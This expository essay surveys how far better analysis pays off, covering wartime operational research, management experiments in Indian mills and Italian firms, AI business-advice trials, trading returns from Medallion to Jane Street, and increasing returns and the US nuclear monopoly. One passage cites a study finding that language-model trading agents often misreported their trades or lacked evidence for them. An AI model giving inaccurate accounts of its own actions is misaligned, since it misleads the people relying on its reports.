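The most likely benefit of listening to the analysts was an earlier exit from the war. About 85 percent of the Americans killed in combat died after 1966, the year McNamara wrote his memorandum. If the analysts had persuaded Johnson to negotiate or withdraw, many of those Americans could have survived, even without a victory.

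Wartime analysis had worked under easier conditions in the Second World War. Patrick Blackett's operational research groups wanted to protect ships and sink U-boats, and they could tell within months whether a new tactic helped. Shipping losses were hard to fake, whereas officers in Vietnam reported the numbers their superiors judged them by. The military could also have learned whether the bombing in Vietnam was helping, because it had the hamlet data, and in 1960 psychologists had published a method of comparing cases on either side of a cutoff. But the computer never saved the unrounded scores, and nobody seems to have made the comparison during the war.

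The enemy adapted in both the Second World War and Vietnam. When U-boats avoided convoys, the supplies got through, which was what the Allies wanted. In Vietnam, insurgents could avoid American troops and keep their forces intact until the Americans went home.

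## How much do better-managed firms produce?

A factory's output is easier to measure than progress in a guerrilla war, and economists can compare thousands that make similar things. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) reports that an American plant at the 90th percentile of productivity in its industry makes on average 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th from the same measured inputs. In some industries the gap is much wider. A plant typically keeps 60 to 80 percent of its lead or lag from one year to the next.

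Output would jump without new machines if better thinking could bring weak plants up to the level of strong ones, but the measured gap between them may have other causes. Syverson calls total factor productivity in some ways "a measure of our ignorance". A plant may look productive because it has better workers, or because it has no local competitors and can charge more. The size of the gap also depends partly on which odd numbers statisticians treat as mistakes. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, found that the figures American plants originally reported are much more spread out than the cleaned version most researchers use.

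*Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2009) estimates that the ratio is about 5 to 1 in China and India. The same method gives a ratio of 3.3 to 1 for the United States, so the countries differ by less than a comparison of 5 with 1.92 suggests. Hsieh and Klenow calculated that if capital and workers were allocated among plants as efficiently as in the United States, manufacturing productivity would rise by 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India, even if no plant improved. An analyst could work out which plants should grow, but banks would have to lend to them and governments would have to stop protecting the others.

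### Scoring management

*Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) measured management practices to find out how much of the gap is due to management. Interviewers telephoned managers at 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, France, Germany and Britain, and scored 18 practices from 1 to 5, covering how a firm monitors production, sets targets, and rewards and promotes people. A factory that deals with faults only when a machine stops gets a low score, and one that records every fault and changes its routines to prevent more gets a high score. The interviewers scored the firms without telling the managers and without knowing how well the firms were doing.

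Firms with higher management scores were more productive and profitable, and more likely to survive. Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017), in *What Drives Differences in Management?*, analyzed a survey of 32,000 American plants and found that management accounts for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, about as much as research and development and twice as much as information technology. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2016), in *Management as a Technology?*, used data on more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries and estimated the share at about 30 percent.

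Because the productivity gap is a ratio, a fifth of it is 1.92 raised to the power 0.2, or 1.14. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of management would then be associated with about 14 percent more output from the same inputs. If the share were 30 percent instead of a fifth, the increase would be about 22 percent.

These surveys can't show that good management causes high productivity. PEDL (2017), a research program on firms in low-income countries, points out that profitable firms may attract better managers.

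### An experiment in Indian cotton mills

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect directly in 28 mills belonging to 17 family firms near Mumbai. An international consulting company spent a month at one or more of each firm's mills, checking which of 38 practices standard in American, European and Japanese factories they followed. The consultants gave each mill they visited detailed recommendations, and at a randomly chosen group of firms they stayed another four months to help carry them out. The firms' remaining mills got no consulting.

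Most of the mills already had data they weren't using. Of the mills that got the extra help, 93 percent had been recording defects in the cloth, but only 29 percent checked the records daily or by type of defect. None had a regular way of acting on what they found.

In the first year, productivity at these mills rose 17 percent compared with the mills that got only recommendations. Output rose by about 9 percent, because workers maintained the looms before they broke down and the mills scrapped less cloth. The rest of the gain came from employing fewer menders, since the cloth was better, and from holding smaller stocks. The researchers estimated that profits rose by $325,000 a year per mill, roughly doubling. PEDL puts the price of the consulting at around $250,000, so it would have paid for itself in about nine months.

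The researchers went back in 2017. Before they did, they and the consultants wrote down how many of the practices they expected to find, and the mills turned out to have kept more than they had predicted. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, give these figures for the average share of the 38 practices in use:

| | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mills with recommendations and four months of help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
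| Mills with recommendations only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The mills that got help had lost 40 percent of their improvement, most often because a new plant manager had arrived. The owners had copied many of the practices to their other mills, which by 2017 were about as well run as the mills that got help.

By then, the firms that had received help were running 51 percent more looms per worker than the others. Bloom and colleagues had no money to collect output figures again, so they used the loom counts to estimate that each worker at the helped firms produced about 35 percent more. With only 17 firms, the estimate is very uncertain. It is good evidence that the advantage lasted, but weak evidence that it grew.

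### Italian managers in America

Italy provides a longer record from a larger group of firms. In the 1950s, as part of the Marshall Plan to rebuild Europe, the United States offered Italian firms study trips to American factories, subsidized loans to buy American machines, or both. After firms in five regions had applied, an unexpected budget cut restricted the program to one small province in each region. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli 2019) compares firms that received what they had applied for with applicants that were excluded because they were outside those provinces.

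According to Microeconomic Insights' *How management practices drive firms’ performance in the long run*, firms that sent managers to America were 15 percent more productive within a year and 49 percent more productive after 15 years. By then 90 percent of them were still in business, compared with 68 percent of the firms that missed out on the trips. The provinces weren't chosen at random, but the two groups of firms had been similar before the cut.

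Firms that received only machines also improved at first, but stopped gaining after about ten years. Firms that received both machines and management advice gained more than the sum of the two separate effects. Management and machines were therefore complements here, so a factory with poor machines would have gained less from good advice.

Better thinking accounts for only part of the 49 percent, because the trained firms could also borrow more easily, bought more equipment and hired more educated managers. Giorcelli's 2016 draft also found somewhat smaller effects after allowing for the firms' power to charge higher prices. The first-year gain of 15 percent is a better guide to what management can do with existing equipment, and is close to the Indian figure.

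Unlike the Indian mills, more than 90 percent of the Italian firms adopted the American practices within three years and were still using them 15 years later. One likely reason is that 88 percent of the managers who had made the trip were still at the same firm.

### Why had nobody claimed the money?

Bloom and colleagues think Indian firms hadn't adopted better management practices mainly because their owners lacked information, even though $250,000 of advice could bring in $325,000 a year. Some owners had never heard of the less common practices. They had heard of others but didn't believe these would be profitable. For example, an owner whose cloth was as good as the neighbors' saw no reason to measure defects every day.

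Lack of trust was another obstacle. The owners gave senior jobs almost entirely to relatives, partly because they feared that outsiders would steal and the courts would do little about it. An owner with few suitable relatives therefore couldn't expand, however well he ran his mill. When the owner of one mill in the experiment died without close male relatives to take over, his widow sold the site for housing.

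The shortage of trusted managers also weakened competition, because it kept well-run firms from growing and driving badly run ones out of business, as they normally would. Bloom and Van Reenen had found a similar pattern in richer countries, where bad management was more common among firms that faced little competition and among family firms that passed control to the eldest son.

Knowledge spreads slowly, even within a company. In the American survey, 40 percent of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm. In Italy, firms that missed the trips learned hardly anything from those that went. The firms that never applied were on average smaller and less productive than those that did.

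The best test of whether firms would use good advice if it were free is the Indian mills that received only recommendations. They raised their use of the practices by 12 percentage points, about a third of the 38-point rise by August 2010 in the mills that also got four months of help. Advice from a stranger may have even less effect, because a well-known consulting company had just spent a month at each mill.

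The consultants needed much of the four months to win the owners' confidence. They started with easy changes in one part of the factory and moved on once the results were visible. An AI adviser could spend just as long on this at far lower cost, and it could check the defect records every day without becoming too busy or resigning. But it would still need the owner to give it access to the records and workers to clean the looms.

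### Advice from AI

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports one of the first experiments with AI advice to businesses, which found no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. Researchers offered some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a WhatsApp adviser that used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and gave the others a standard business guide. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15 percent better.

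In the published version of their study, Otis, Clarke and colleagues report that the struggling owners asked similar questions to the other group and got similar answers, but chose different advice to follow. They reject the explanation in an earlier version, that the struggling owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. A list of ten reasonable suggestions can do harm if the owner follows the two that don't suit the business. Later models give better advice than GPT-4 did, which should make a bad choice less likely, but a model without first-hand information about the shop may still fail to identify which suggestion fits.

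AI has had more consistent effects on narrow jobs, where workers make fewer decisions about how to use it. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, describes a customer support trial in which AI suggestions raised productivity by 15 percent on average and by up to 30 percent among less experienced staff. The suggestions helped novices answer more like the best agents. In telemarketing, however, the most skilled agents gained the most.

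*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang, 2025) reports experiments in which a large online retailer tried AI in several parts of its business, across millions of customers and products. The effect on sales ranged from nothing to 16.3 percent, depending on how much the AI improved on the retailer's existing methods. The retailer used the same inputs and charged the same prices in each comparison, so a rise in sales was a gain in productivity. Some of the extra sales may have been taken from other shops, in which case the economy as a whole gained less than the retailer did.

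*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports the largest effect, from a trial with 515 fast-growing startups. All the firms got access to leading AI models, credits to pay for using them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied examples of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business skills. The firms that studied the examples found 44 percent more uses for AI than the other firms and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted no more workers than the other firms did, and 39.5 percent less outside investment.

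The gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the average doesn't show that a typical startup nearly doubled its revenue. For example, average revenue would be 1.9 times as high if nine firms in ten earned $10,000 whether or not they saw the examples, and the tenth earned $290,000 instead of $110,000. The firms were also very young. One went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week program by automating the way it prepared bids, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

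Both groups had the same AI, so the difference came from knowing where to use it. Knowing where to use AI is also a kind of thinking, and a capable model might eventually do it unprompted. The startups could act on an idea immediately because their founders were in charge and much of their work was on computers. A textile firm with three mills and a skeptical owner would take longer to make the same change.

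AI's effects look less dramatic in surveys of ordinary firms. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that American firms using AI in more parts of their business tend to perform better, but this may be because successful firms have more time and money to experiment. Two thirds of the firms that use AI use it to help people with their tasks, and only 2 percent report cutting jobs because of it.

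### How large is the gain, and why does it stop?

The productivity gaps allow a rough estimate of what firms could gain by copying the best. Suppose a middling plant lies halfway between the 10th and 90th percentiles, in the sense that it is ahead of one by the same ratio as it is behind the other. In the United States the 90th-percentile plant is then √1.92, or 1.39, times as productive. The table shows how much the middling plant would gain by catching up:

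| What it copies | If the 90–10 ratio is 1.92 | If the ratio is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that makes the other plant more productive | 39% | 124% |
| Management, if that explains 30 percent of the gap | 10% | 27% |
| Management, if that explains a fifth of the gap | 7% | 17% |

The estimate in the first row is too high to be the effect of advice alone, because it includes better machines, higher prices and errors in the data. The other two fit reasonably well with the experiments, which found gains of 15 to 17 percent in firms that started out badly managed. With better management and their existing equipment, American manufacturers might therefore produce about a tenth more, and those in poorer countries perhaps a fifth or a quarter more. If good management took ten years to spread, a gain of 10 percent would add about 1 percentage point a year to manufacturing growth, but only for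 those ten years.

Better management can raise a machine's output only until the machine runs all the time and makes no defective goods. If looms stand idle for 20 percent of the day, perfect maintenance and scheduling can raise output by 25 percent. If the mill also scraps 5 percent of its cloth, eliminating every defect adds about another 5 percent, and any further gain requires faster looms.

A firm can go further if the best known practice improves. In the decades after World War II, Toyota cut the time it took to change the dies in its large presses from hours to minutes, which let it make small batches and keep much less stock. No carmaker could have learned to do this by copying the best factories of 1950. Toyota is the usual example of a company where each improvement leads to the next, because workers keep measuring and changing what they do. Bloom and colleagues looked for this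 pattern in Indian mills, but found that every mill that had received help was using fewer of the practices in 2017 than in 2011.

AI managers might do better, since a shortage of managers' time was one reason the mills slipped back. They could also look for methods that no factory uses yet, so the 90th percentile of today's plants doesn't limit what they could achieve. But they would have to try each new method on real machines, and it may take months to learn whether a change in maintenance makes the looms break down less often.

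## How much money can better analysis win in financial markets?

A trader needs little except a forecast and money to bet on it, whereas a textile mill needs looms as well as good advice. Two traders can usually buy the same share at nearly the same price, so if one of them earns more year after year without taking more risk, better analysis is a likely reason. This makes markets one of the cleanest tests of how much thinking can earn, though not a perfect one, because some firms also pay for faster connections, better data or cheaper loans. Traders can use their winnings to buy factories and labor.

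### Why prices leave something to earn

Suppose a share sells for $100, but careful study of the company would show that the share is worth $102. If the price jumped to $102 as soon as the first analyst tried to buy, the analyst would earn nothing for the work. Analysts would then stop doing research, and prices would stop reflecting it. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz concluded that prices can't reflect all available information if gathering it is costly.

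In their model, traders can pay for information about a share or simply look at its price. The price is an imperfect guide because it also moves when the supply of shares changes for unrelated reasons, such as an owner selling to buy a house. As more traders pay for information, the price reveals more of it to everyone else, so paying gives each trader less of an advantage. More traders buy the information until the gain from having it only just covers its cost.

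Cheaper analysis makes prices more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily make analysts richer. If AI cut everyone's research costs by 90 percent, competition would shrink trading profits too. A trader who was the only one with cheaper analysis would do much better, because prices would still leave enough profit to cover rivals' higher costs.

### Why a skilled fund stops growing

*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) explains why even very good fund managers may not beat the market for their investors. Investors send more money to managers who have done well. As the fund grows, the manager has to spread research more thinly and make larger trades, which move prices more.

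Suppose a manager's choices beat the market by 4 percent a year before costs, and costs take 1 percent of the fund for every billion dollars in it. A $1 billion fund gains $40 million over the market and loses $10 million to costs, which leaves $30 million. A $2 billion fund nets $40 million, a $3 billion fund nets $30 million, and a $4 billion fund nets nothing. The manager does best by running $2 billion and charging a 2 percent fee, which takes the whole $40 million and leaves investors with the market return. A manager who beat the market by 8 percent before costs would run $4 billion and keep $160 million, four times as much.

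Investors' returns are therefore a poor measure of skill. Berk and Green's 2002 working paper found that the flow of money between funds and the rate at which funds closed were consistent with 80 percent of managers having enough skill to earn back their fees. That figure depends on the details of their model. In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, Farnsworth (2025) says the model contains errors in how it treats funds that gains or losses have moved away from their best size.

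### How much can one trader buy?

The main cost of size is price impact, the movement of a market price against a trader that the trader's own orders cause. Studies of many markets have found that it grows roughly with the square root of the amount traded:

impact = c·σv·√(Q/V)

Here Q is the size of the order, V is the total trading in that share on a normal day, and σv is the share's daily volatility, or roughly how far its price moves in a typical day. The constant c is usually near 1. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far.

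The best evidence comes from Japan, in Sato and Kanazawa's *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024). They used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019 to estimate the exponent, which is 0.5 for a square root, for each frequently traded stock in each of two periods. The 2,299 estimates averaged 0.489, or 0.500 after correction for a small bias in the method, and c averaged 0.84. Separate estimates for 1,293 active traders gave an average exponent of 0.493.

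Large traders already split their orders, and the law describes the combined impact of the pieces, so splitting doesn't avoid it. But c may vary between traders, so skill may reduce a trader's impact somewhat. Some of the measured impact may also be due to news, since well-informed traders buy just before prices would have risen anyway.

Suppose a trader expects a share to gain α more than the market expects, and take c as 1. The profit is

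Q·(α − σv·√(Q/V))

A larger order earns the gain on more shares but pays a worse price for all of them. The profit peaks at

Q/V = (α/1.5σv)²

If α is 0.5 percent and σv is 2 percent, the best order is 2.8 percent of daily volume. For a share with $1 billion of daily trading, that is $28 million. Price impact uses up two thirds of the expected gain, and the trader keeps about $46,000. The best possible profit is 4α³V/27σv², so it rises with the cube of α:

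| Expected gain (α) | Best order, as a share of daily volume | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.7% | $5,800 |
| 0.5% | 2.8% | $46,000 |
| 1% | 11% | $370,000 |
| 2% | 44% | $3 million |

A forecast with twice the expected gain earns eight times as much, because the trader makes twice the profit per dollar on an order four times as large. The dollar amounts are rough. Real orders fill gradually, so the trader pays less than the full price impact on the first shares bought, but selling the shares later also moves the price. The last row is also doubtful, because other traders would notice someone doing 44 percent of the day's buying.

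The cube law holds only up to the size of the mispricing. If a share is 1 percent too cheap, even a perfect forecaster can't expect to gain 2 percent. Profits also fall quickly when rivals make the same discovery. If two traders find the same 0.5 percent gain and each places the order that maximizes their own profit, they earn $20,000 each. Ten traders earn about $1,350 each, and a hundred earn $15 each.

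### Medallion

The Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies is the most successful known example of analysis in markets. Jim Simons, a mathematician and former codebreaker, founded the firm in 1982. Institutional Investor reports that Medallion returned 66 percent a year before fees and 39 percent after fees from 1988 to 2021. The firm has about 300 employees, 90 of them with PhDs in mathematics, physics and similar fields.

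According to Whyte (2020), the Medallion Fund did not have a losing year before fees between 1988 and 2018. Robert Mercer, who used to help run the firm that manages the fund, reportedly said that it was right on 50.75 percent of its trades. Medallion made millions of trades. If bets are independent and equal in size, a trader who is right that often has a 68 percent chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets and a 93 percent chance after 10,000.

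Finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 growing at Medallion's rate before fees would have become almost $400 million by the end of 2018. Someone who moved the same $100 each month into whichever of shares or Treasury bills was about to do better would have ended up with only $331,288. A very large number of forecasts that are each slightly better than chance can therefore be worth more than one perfect forecast a month.

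But nobody could have earned those returns on a large and growing fortune. Medallion took no new outside money after 1993, and it stayed at about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018 by paying out its profits. If it had reinvested everything at 66 percent a year, it would have passed $900 billion in nine years, far more than its strategy could have used. According to The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry*, its trading profits since 1988 came to about $100 billion, or roughly $3 billion a year.

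Renaissance's funds for outsiders have had much lower returns than Medallion. In 2018 Medallion gained 76 percent, while two of the outside funds gained 8.5 and 3.2 percent. The larger one, RIEF, gained 22.7 percent in 2024 but lost 14.4 percent in October 2025 alone. It recovered in November and was then up 2.3 percent for the year, according to Taub (2025), in *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*. RIEF manages almost $20 billion and follows a different strategy from Medallion, so fund size may not explain the whole gap. Still, Renaissance evidently couldn't apply Medallion's methods to all the money investors would have given it.

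Cornell found no convincing explanation for Medallion's record. Campbell Harvey, another finance professor, credits low trading costs, the limit on the fund's size, and low staff turnover, which keeps its methods secret. Gregory Zuckerman, who wrote a book about the firm, adds that Medallion could borrow a lot of money cheaply. Borrowing multiplies returns, so the 66 percent return overstates how good the forecasts were.

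### Being right too early

Borrowing is dangerous even for traders whose forecasts are right. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund founded in 1994, looked for pairs of similar bonds whose prices had drifted apart. It bought the cheaper bond, bet against the more expensive one and waited for the gap to close. The gaps were tiny, so LTCM borrowed heavily to profit from them. By early 1998 it had borrowed more than $25 for every dollar of its own, and a net loss of 4 percent on its holdings was enough to ruin it.

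In August 1998 Russia defaulted on some of its debt, and frightened investors rushed into the safest bonds. The price gaps that Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had bet would close widened instead. The fund lost about $4.6 billion in a few months, and other traders made its position worse by selling what they expected it would have to sell. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for 14 banks and brokers to take over the fund for $3.6 billion, and they later made a profit as the gaps narrowed. LTCM's partners, two of whom had won the Nobel prize in economics the year before, were right about many of the prices but didn't have enough money to wait for the gaps to close.

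Something similar happened in July 2026 to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had built up to $45 billion by betting on companies that supply AI. The fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own (Roytburg 2026, *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*). Even at three dollars, a 25 percent fall in the value of its holdings would have wiped it out. Some of its main stocks fell 30 percent. Banks demanded more collateral, and rivals who had worked out the fund's holdings bet against them.

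The fund sold most of its public shares to the hedge fund Citadel at more than 10 percent below the market price, and survived with $10 billion. *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* (Sosnick, 2026) describes how prices rallied once the fund was no longer being forced to sell. The fund lost 67 percent that month but was still up 80 percent for the year, so its forecasts had been very profitable. They may or may not prove right in the long run, but with less debt the fund could have held its shares long enough to find out.

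### How large are the winnings?

The trading firm Jane Street earned $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025 with only 3,500 employees, a Wall Street record, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). Its rivals Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities made $12.3 billion and $12.2 billion, as reported in *Jane Street Made A Record $40 Billion In Trading Revenue Last Year*. Together the three made about $64 billion:

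| | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Medallion's average trading profit | 3 |
| Jane Street's trading revenue, 2025 | 40 |
| The three trading firms' revenue, 2025 | 64 |
| Apple's profit, fiscal 2025 | 112 |
| US military spending, 2024 | about 1,000 |
| World military spending, 2024 | about 2,700 |
| US corporate profits | about 4,000 |

The trading firms' figures are revenue, from which the firms still have to pay staff and other costs. Jane Street's total also includes gains on long-term investments, such as its stake in Anthropic. Much of the rest comes from matching buyers with sellers, which requires capital and fast computers as well as good forecasts.

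Even so, $40 billion is about what Italy or Poland spends on its armed forces in a year, and more than the Manhattan Project cost (roughly $35 billion in today's money). A small group of very good analysts can therefore earn enough to pay for a large industrial project, if others will sell them the materials and do the work. But the winnings are small compared with the output of a large economy or the military budget of the United States.

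The capacity formula implies that much better forecasts could earn far more. If a firm had a new 0.5 percent edge every day in shares with $1 trillion in total daily trading, the formula gives a profit of about $12 billion a year. With a 1 percent edge, it gives $93 billion. But that money would have to come from other traders, who would probably trade less or change their methods once they were losing so much.

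The biggest firms also take large risks. Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026, partly on its stake in Situational Awareness and partly on Asian shares (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). By mid-August, it had still made more than $40 billion for the year.

### Can AI systems beat the market?

Most publicly tested AI traders have shown little skill. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six small and medium-sized language models through replays of the American stock market in 2020, 2022 and 2026. In the median run, 78 percent of the return came from holding shares in general or from favoring one type of share, such as those of fast-growing companies. None of the 91 runs earned a statistically significant return beyond that. A typical decision did better than 54 percent of random choices from the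 same industry on the same day, where 50 percent would mean no skill.

Earlier successes may have been artifacts of flawed tests. Wang tested a simple rule of buying a share after good earnings news and betting against it after bad news. The rule seemed to gain 0.32 percent per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date, but some of those headlines had come out after the market closed. When the test allowed trades only after publication, the rule lost 0.07 percent. A model's training data may also include the outcomes it is tested on. Without being shown any data, one model ranked stock moves in 2022 with a correlation of 0.69, but the correlation was only 0.25 for months after its training ended.

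*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) hid company names and dates from its models and also found little evidence of lasting skill at picking stocks. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models live on Chinese shares, checking whether they reported their trades accurately and had evidence for them. It found at least one failure on these checks at 73 percent of the points where the models traded.

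These tests are weak evidence of what the strongest systems can do. Wang's models traded shares in 56 of America's largest companies once a week, using public headlines and prices that thousands of professionals also study. A firm with a better model, private data and a profitable strategy would have strong reason not to publish its results.

If many firms use similar models, they may find the same opportunities and compete the gains away. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models this and estimates that a profitable pattern now loses half its value in 18 months, compared with about five years before AI, so it would earn only about a third as much over its lifetime. However, Meng and Chen tested the model on simulated data, so the 18 months is more an illustration than a measurement. Bridgewater, an investment firm that is building an artificial investor, argues in *Learning to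 Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* that when every investor has the same information, an edge has to come from judgment that others lack.

The leading firms don't seem to have lost their edge yet. In a note to colleagues after the July losses, Jane Street partner Turner Batty wrote that the firm's short-term trading seemed "more profitable than ever". But Batty had reason to reassure them. Trading volumes were also high, which helps such firms even if their forecasts haven't improved.

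## When do small advantages grow into dominance?

The Medallion fund could not keep reinvesting its winnings, because larger orders would have moved prices against it. In other fields winning makes the next win easier. Economists call this increasing returns. In *Increasing Returns*, the economist Brian Arthur uses hydroelectric power to illustrate the opposite, diminishing returns. Norway has a limited number of good sites for dams, so hydropower becomes more expensive as it expands and ends up sharing the market with oil.

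### Gasoline, steam and an urn

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) modeled two technologies that improve as more people adopt them, such as gasoline and steam cars in the 1890s. Half the buyers naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other. They arrive in random order, and each picks whichever is worth more to them at that moment.

Suppose some buyers prefer gasoline cars and others prefer steam. Each buyer values their favorite kind at $1,000 and the other at $800, and every car sold adds $10 to the value of its kind because engineers learn from it. At first everyone buys their favorite, so the lead changes at random, as if each sale were decided by a coin toss. But once gasoline is more than 20 cars ahead, even steam fans buy gasoline, and every later sale widens the gap. At the start, each technology has a 50 percent chance of reaching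 that lead first. If gasoline gets 10 cars ahead, its chance rises to about 75 percent.

A better technology is more likely to win, but it can still lose. If gasoline cars were worth $100 more to everybody, gasoline would need a lead of only about 10 cars to win, while steam would need about 30. Gasoline would then win roughly three times in four, and steam would win the rest. A small subsidy can't reverse the result later, because after another 1,000 sales a steam fan would give up about $10,000 in value by choosing steam.

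Arthur thinks gasoline gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline designs were temporarily better than steam cars. As evidence that steam had promise, he cites a 1970 study which concluded that a steam engine could weigh about as much as a gasoline engine and use no more fuel. That makes steam a plausible competitor, but it doesn't show that drivers would have been better off with steam. Arthur also notes that the two technologies can share the market if both eventually stop improving.

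Hand's *History Matters* explains a simpler version of this process using an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color. The share of red balls eventually settles, but every final share is equally likely. Early luck therefore has a lasting effect, though neither color has to dominate.

One side comes to dominate only if the leader's chance of winning the next contest is greater than its share of past wins. Suppose two firms' chances of winning the next customer follow the ratio form of the contest success function, with past sales as their strengths. If the decisiveness parameter m is 1, each firm's chance equals its share of past sales, as in the urn. If m is 2, a firm with 60 percent of past sales has a 69 percent chance of winning the next customer, and one of the firms eventually wins almost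 every customer. If m is below 1, the firms' shares drift toward equality.

Hand used an urn with three colors to model the competition between types of nuclear reactor. Hand gave light-water reactors four balls at the start and their two rivals one each, because the US Navy had already studied light water for submarines. In ten simulations, light water came first nine times and last once.

### Superstars

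In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why the best performers earn far more than others who are nearly as good. One reason is that customers don't consider several mediocre performances as good as one excellent one. Living Economics' *The Economics of Superstars* gives the example that most people would pay over 10 percent more for a surgeon who saves 10 percent more lives. The other reason is that some performers can serve a huge audience at little extra cost. A singer can sell the same recording to everyone, while a surgeon can operate on only a few patients a day, which leaves work for other surgeons.

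If a million people each buy one $10 album by one of two singers, and all of them find the same singer 1 percent better, that singer's albums bring in $10 million and the other's bring in nothing. Real audiences disagree about who is better, so the runner-up still earns something. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* reports that U2 earned $69 million in a year when Aerosmith earned $25 million.

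Large firms may have a similar advantage. The economist Jan Eeckhout, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of Dominant Superstar Firms* (2022), points out that research, advertising and managers' salaries are largely fixed costs, so a firm's average cost falls as it sells more. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2017), in *Concentrating on the Fall of the Labor Share*, measured how much of each American industry's sales went to its four largest firms:

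| Sector | First year | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 38% | 43% |
| Retail | 15% | 30% |
| Wholesale | 22% | 28% |
| Services | 11% | 15% |
| Finance | 24% | 35% |
| Utilities and transportation | 29% | 37% |

(The first year is 1982, or 1992 for the last two rows.) In manufacturing, the industries that became most concentrated also had the fastest growth in productivity and in patents per worker. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found similar trends in Europe, where regulators had been stricter with large firms. They concluded that weak competition policy was probably not the main cause of rising concentration, and that the most productive firms were winning more customers.

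In *From Good to Bad Concentration?* (2019), Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon accept this explanation for the 1990s but not for later years. After 2000, industries that became more concentrated tended to have slower productivity growth and faster price increases, and leading firms became harder to displace. They also find that concentration stayed roughly stable in Europe, which had the same technology, so the two teams disagree about both the explanation and what happened in Europe.

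Rising profit margins don't show whether firms became dominant by being better or by shutting out rivals, because either would raise margins. ITIF's *Monopoly Myths* (2020) cites an estimate that American firms' prices rose from 21 percent above the cost of making one more unit in 1980 to 61 percent above it. A firm can also win its position by being better and then keep it by shutting out rivals.

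American corporate assets were concentrated long before the internet. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found that the largest 1 percent of corporations owned 70 percent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 percent recently. But the largest corporations weren't the same ones throughout, so these figures don't show that a firm that gets ahead stays ahead. Success in one industry also doesn't usually spread to others, though Amazon is an exception. Autor and colleagues report that the largest firm in a typical industry was active in 13 other industries in 1982 but in fewer than 9 in 2012.

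### Conquest, imitation and coalitions

States can reinvest their winnings too. After the British East India Company gained control of Bengal's taxes in 1765, it used them to pay Indian soldiers, who conquered more of India. Rivals such as Mysore and the Marathas copied European drill and artillery, but they rarely fought the Company together, and it defeated them one at a time.

Napoleon also made conquered countries pay for his wars and supply soldiers. At first he too beat his enemies separately. But they copied his methods, and in 1813 Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sweden and Britain fought him at once and won.

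Technological leads can disappear without a war. Britain's early lead in steam power and textiles helped pay for the navy that protected its trade. Parliament banned the export of many machines, but foreigners smuggled them out and hired British mechanics. By 1913 the United States and Germany each made more than twice as much steel as Britain.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, which gave it one of the largest technological leads any country has ever had. The lead lasted only about four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949 with some help from espionage. That summer the CIA still thought the most likely date for a Soviet test was mid-1953.

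The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 gave the United States little control over Soviet behavior. During those four years the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs, and an airlift kept the city supplied. The bomb may have discouraged Stalin from attacking western Europe, but it isn't clear that he wanted to.

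One reason the American nuclear monopoly did not lead to dominance is that the United States had few bombs, about 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. The Harmon Report, written by a committee of American officers in May 1949, estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people and reduce industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but concluded that this would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of western Europe.

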